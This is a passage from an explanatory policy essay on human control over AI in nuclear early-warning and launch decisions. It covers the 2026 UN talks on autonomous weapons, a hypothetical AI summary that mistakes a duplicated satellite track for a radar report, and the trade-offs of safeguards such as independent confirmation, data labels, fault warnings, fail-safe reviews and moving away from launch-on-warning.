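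On 21 November the treaty's member states agreed to spend two more years on the text. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they promised only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) says the experts may recommend whether the accord should be binding. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

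### A human decision on a faulty summary

Suppose a president reads an AI summary stating that satellites and radar confirm an attack, but the software has mistaken a copy of the satellite track for a radar report. The president orders a launch, and officers carry it out. The table applies each rule to this case.

| Rule | What it requires | Would this launch break it? |
|---|---|---|
| US–China statements, 2024 | People control the decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
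| US law, 2024 | People act to carry out the order | No |
| US nuclear policy, 2022 | People take part in critical steps that inform the president | Only if nobody took part in preparing the summary |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | People can exercise appropriate judgement over a weapon's use of force | Probably not |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Users have training in AI's limits and automation bias | Only if they had no such training |
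| UN experts' text, 2026 | People exercise judgement and control over weapons that can attack on their own | Probably not, because people launched the weapons |

Requiring a human to decide does not protect against a decision based on a faulty summary. The American policy comes closest to providing that protection, but it does not specify what the person in the loop must do, so an officer who skims the summary and forwards it still counts as having taken part. The policy would be more useful if it required a specific check, such as comparing every claim of confirmation with the original sensor reports before the summary reaches the president.

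NTI likewise objects that it is unclear what human control means if leaders rely on AI assessments, or if AI has shortened decision time so much that they have to. An earlier study, NTI (2025), drew on interviews with 32 experts and responded to the concern that a human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient when technology makes the information unreliable. In a *Foreign Affairs* article, published in Bulgarian by Dnes.bg as *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*, Erin Dumbacher argues that people should keep control of early-warning systems too, at least until engineers can stop AI models from inventing facts.

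The narrower rules still have value. A state that obeyed the US–China commitment could not build an AI version of Dead Hand that decided to launch. States can also agree more easily on who gives an order than on how intelligence staff should check a report.

### Safeguards and their costs

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for turning the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. One possible safeguard is to require independent confirmation before anyone treats an alarm as an attack. Suppose a satellite system and a radar system are each as accurate as the warning system in the earlier example. If their errors are independent and both must report an attack, false alarms fall from one in 100 quiet periods to one in 10,000, but missed attacks rise from 1% to about 2%.

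An enemy could make that drawback much worse by disabling the satellites before attacking, since radar warnings could then never get the required confirmation. The rule would need an exception for lost sensors, which would bring back some of the false alarms. AI also cannot remove the wait for confirmation, because a ground radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the radar's horizon. The source labels proposed in Eurasia Review would stay attached to data through every system and help officers see whether two reports are independent. Every system handling the data, including allies' systems, would have to preserve the labels.

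Displays could also show the age of data and any known sensor faults. Age matters for intelligence as well as missile tracks, since a report that an enemy's leaders have moved to a bunker may be hours old when it appears beside a fresh radar detection. Showing the time of observation takes only a little screen space and attention. Fault warnings are riskier. Suppose a sensor misses 1% of attacks, and software wrongly marks it as faulty in 2% of the attacks it detects. If officers dismissed every alarm marked this way, missed attacks would rise to about 3%. An enemy might also jam sensors to trigger fault warnings. Officers who see a fault warning should therefore check another sensor rather than dismiss the alarm.

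NTI recommends fail-safe reviews, in which independent experts periodically examine nuclear and related systems for ways that accidents, misjudgements or unauthorised people could lead to the use of a weapon. A reviewer in 1979, for example, might have questioned why NORAD's test messages had the same format as attack warnings. Williams argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. The reviews need people who understand both nuclear operations and advanced AI, and Williams observes that few do. A review can also become outdated when a supplier updates its AI model. Because the reviews aim to prevent unintended use, reviewers may recommend extra checks without asking how many real warnings those checks would delay. They could reduce that risk by testing each proposed check against simulated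 attacks as well as false alarms.

Training with missing, late or contradictory data would prepare staff for failures that ordinary exercises leave out. The experiments on AI advice suggest that knowing a system's particular faults helps people catch its errors. Eurasia Review also proposes trials in which organisers deliberately introduce faults. Such exercises take staff and equipment away from other work, and careless organisers could repeat the 1979 accident by letting simulated data into a live system. Staff who see a fault in every exercise may also learn to dismiss alarms. Some scenarios should therefore include both a broken sensor and a genuine attack, so that trainees cannot succeed just by distrusting the equipment.

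None of these measures gives a president more time if war plans require a decision before the missiles land. The Elders, a group of former political leaders and other public figures, want states to give leaders more time to decide and to move away from launch-on-warning, which means firing nuclear weapons while an attack is still on its way. Suppose a launch in response to a false alarm is 100 times as bad as waiting through a real attack. Launching then does less expected harm than waiting only if the probability of a real attack is above 100/101, or about 99%. With the attack rate and sensors assumed earlier, two independent alarms raise that probability to 49.5%, and three leave it just short of the threshold.

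A country with submarines at sea could wait until an attack landed and still retaliate, and the explosions would remove any doubt that the attack was real. Launching early would save missiles in their silos, but it would not stop the warheads heading for cities. A country that waited would lose many of its land-based weapons and perhaps its president, so it would need commanders and communications that could survive. If an enemy thought they could not, a policy of waiting might make a surprise attack more tempting.

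Waiting is riskier for a country whose weapons are mostly on land and easy to find. If its leaders thought a mistaken launch was only twice as bad as losing the ability to retaliate, their threshold for launching would be 67%, and three independent alarms would be more than enough to meet it. Such a country would have to make its forces harder to destroy before it could safely wait, which could take years and look threatening to its neighbours.
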